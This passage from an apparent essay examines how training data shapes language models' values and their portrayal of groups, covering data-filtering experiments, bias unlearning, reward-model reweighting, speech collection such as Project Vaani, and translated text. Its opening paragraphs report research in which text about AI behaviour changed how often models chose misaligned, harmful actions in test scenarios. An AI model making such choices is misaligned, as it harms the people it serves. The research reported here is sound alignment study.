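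The researchers had generated both kinds of document to match the situations in their test questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question, so some of the effect could have been specific to those situations. They also asked questions for which they had generated no documents. On these, the text about good behaviour reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, so its effect carried over to new situations. The text about bad behaviour had no effect.

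Here 1% was enough, although 20% was too little for the biographies. These models were much larger, but the two kinds of text also differ. Millions of documents made the same simple point, that an AI considers a harmful action and chooses an acceptable one, while the biographies contained more than a million unrelated facts. A group that writes a small share of a corpus can therefore have a strong influence if its writers agree with one another and few other people write about the subject, as with state media.

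The benefit largely survived post-training, and it also appeared when the documents were added only near the end of pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added about a tenth as many documents, all in the last 1% of pretraining, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. If the same is true of other subjects, a developer could train an existing model on a neglected group's writing without repeating all of its pretraining.

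Tice and colleagues suggest that the effect of the text about bad behaviour reversed after post-training because a behaviour is easier to correct if the model has already seen many examples of it. It is therefore harder to predict how added text will affect the finished assistant than how it will affect the base model. The test was simple, with two possible actions per question, and the cost of pretraining limited the researchers to one model for each version of the text.

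### Corrections after pretraining

Other methods adjust the trained model instead of the corpus. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BiasUnlearn, which trains a model on pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. One sentence in each pair fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The training makes the stereotyped sentence less probable and the other more probable, while keeping the model's predictions for unrelated text close to what they were. If the model starts to favour the sentences that contradict the stereotype, the method swaps the roles of the two sets of sentences.

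The main test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair, with 50% as the ideal. BiasUnlearn brought Llama 3 8B from 67.7% to 51.7% and Mistral 7B from 65.2% to 49.9%, with little loss of general language ability. It also worked on a second set of sentence pairs that the models had not trained on.

The researchers then added the parameter changes they had calculated for the base models to the post-trained versions. The post-trained Llama model's score fell from 66.0% to 50.8%, slightly closer to 50% than the 48.4% it reached after direct treatment. They conclude that stereotypes form in pretraining and persist through post-training, which is consistent with reward models inheriting values. The two versions of each model share most of their parameters, so the result shows that they store these associations in a similar way, but not that the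 usual post-training could never remove them.

A score of 50% means only that the model has no preference between two sentences, not that its portrayal of a group resembles what members would say about themselves. The sentences also name the group, but Hofmann and colleagues found that a model's output can be favorable to African Americans when they are named and still be harsh toward people because of their dialect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many countries, ethnic groups and religions do not appear in the training pairs.

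Researchers can also reweight the preference data used to train reward models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce a reward model's bias toward long, elaborately formatted answers. They estimated how each pair of answers in a preference dataset affected the model's accuracy on selected tests, then reweighted the pairs and trained the model again. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the better answer was the plainer one, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when it was the more elaborate one.

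The model became less biased, but its overall accuracy stayed almost the same. A more detailed set of targets gave a smaller correction and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but lowered accuracy on a separate test by 4.3 points. The weights calculated for one Gemma model also worked on a smaller and a larger one, and partly on a Llama model.

In principle, the method can reduce any bias that a test can measure. To correct a skew in values, a developer would need a test based on the target population's own judgments and a dataset with pairs that differ in the relevant value. If hardly any pairs set independence against family, as seems true of ordinary preference data, no reweighting will teach a reward model how people rank the two values.

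### Collecting speech and writing

Someone has to produce text where none exists. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation brought together 60 organisations to improve AI in neglected languages. Their shared goal, set out in the foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, is that within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages today's models serve poorly should be able to use AI in their own language and voice. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, the African research network Masakhane, India's AI4Bharat, a Senegalese government ministry and UNICEF.

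The partners in a coalition launched by the Gates Foundation plan to build open collections of language data, create tests of progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy and consent. They also want the communities that supply data to own part of the work. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that many details are still open, including how to govern the coalition, though a secretariat will track what each partner has promised.

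The goal counts everyone who can use AI, whether or not a model has learned from their writing or speech. A company could make a model usable in Hausa by translating each question into English and each answer back, without collecting any Hausa. That would help someone asking about a crop disease. But the answers would still come mainly from English-language authors, so someone asking how to settle a family dispute would get those authors' advice translated into Hausa.

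The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), a signatory, criticises the technology industry for treating multilingual access as a basic translation problem. It wants systems to take account of dialect, slang, idiom and cultural context. In an example Pollard takes from a Gates Foundation report, a pregnant Malawian woman says that her waters have broken, and a model might translate this as saying she has "thrown away water". Better data on how people in Malawi speak would prevent that kind of error, whoever supplied the model's medical knowledge.

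Project Vaani, which Google funds, is collecting speech on a much larger scale. It aims to record more than 150,000 hours across India, covering every district and including dialects within the larger languages. At 120 words a minute, that much continuous speech would contain about 1.1 billion words, which is similar to the amount of text in the small language of the worked example but is spread across a whole country's languages. If the project divided the time evenly among India's nearly 800 districts, each would get about 190 hours, or 1.4 million words.

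Such a collection is therefore tiny compared with a web corpus, but it covers the population better. Recording in every district reaches people who have never published anything online, which helps meet the condition that every kind of person has some chance of being in the data. The speakers also need to be representative of their district, which depends on how the project recruits them. If recruiters mainly approach students with smartphones, the recordings will cover every district but still miss most farmers.

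What speakers talk about also matters. Reading a prepared sentence aloud teaches a model how a dialect sounds, but describing a wedding or a quarrel also supplies the speaker's knowledge and opinions. A model that learns only from text needs a transcript of the recording, and a transcriber who standardizes the grammar removes some of the dialect the project set out to collect.

### Translated and synthetic text

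Translation is the quickest way to produce more text in a small language, but it can bring the majority's authors back in. Consider the earlier example in which 80% of the weddings described in a second language last more than a day, compared with 5% of those in English. A model that kept the two languages completely separate would answer 80% when asked in the second language. Now suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens by speakers of that language and adds 9 billion tokens translated from English, with weddings equally common in both. The proportion of long weddings in the enlarged corpus is

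0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%

The same model would now answer 12.5%. This is the same error that a single shared concept of a wedding produced before, but it now comes from the text in the second language itself, not from the model mixing up the languages. A program that measures languages' shares of the corpus would report a tenfold improvement.

Text written by a language model carries a similar risk. A model asked to write Hausa stories will draw on the ideas of Hausa life in its training text, and if those come from English-language authors, the stories will reflect those authors' ideas. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of synthetic text changed how models behaved. Adding such text to a small language's training data might make a model more fluent while teaching it another group's customs, much as imitations of African American English can teach a model the dialect's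 features without its speakers' views.

No one appears to have measured how much translated or synthetic text distorts a model's representation of a language's speakers. The damage should depend on the subject. Translated chemistry lessons would do little harm, and they could help a model answer factual questions in Yorùbá that it can already answer in English. Translated advice columns are riskier. Common tests could miss the problem, because a test translated from English gives a model credit for reproducing what English-language authors wrote.

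Developers could limit the damage by marking every translated or synthetic document as such. Gao and colleagues' models learned to associate web addresses with kinds of source, and a model might similarly learn to tell translations from original writing. Users could then prompt it for original writing. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model with the labels and one without, and compare both models' answers with those of a few hundred randomly chosen speakers. Although that many speakers could not supply enough text to train a model, their answers would be enough to reveal an error as large as the one in the wedding example.
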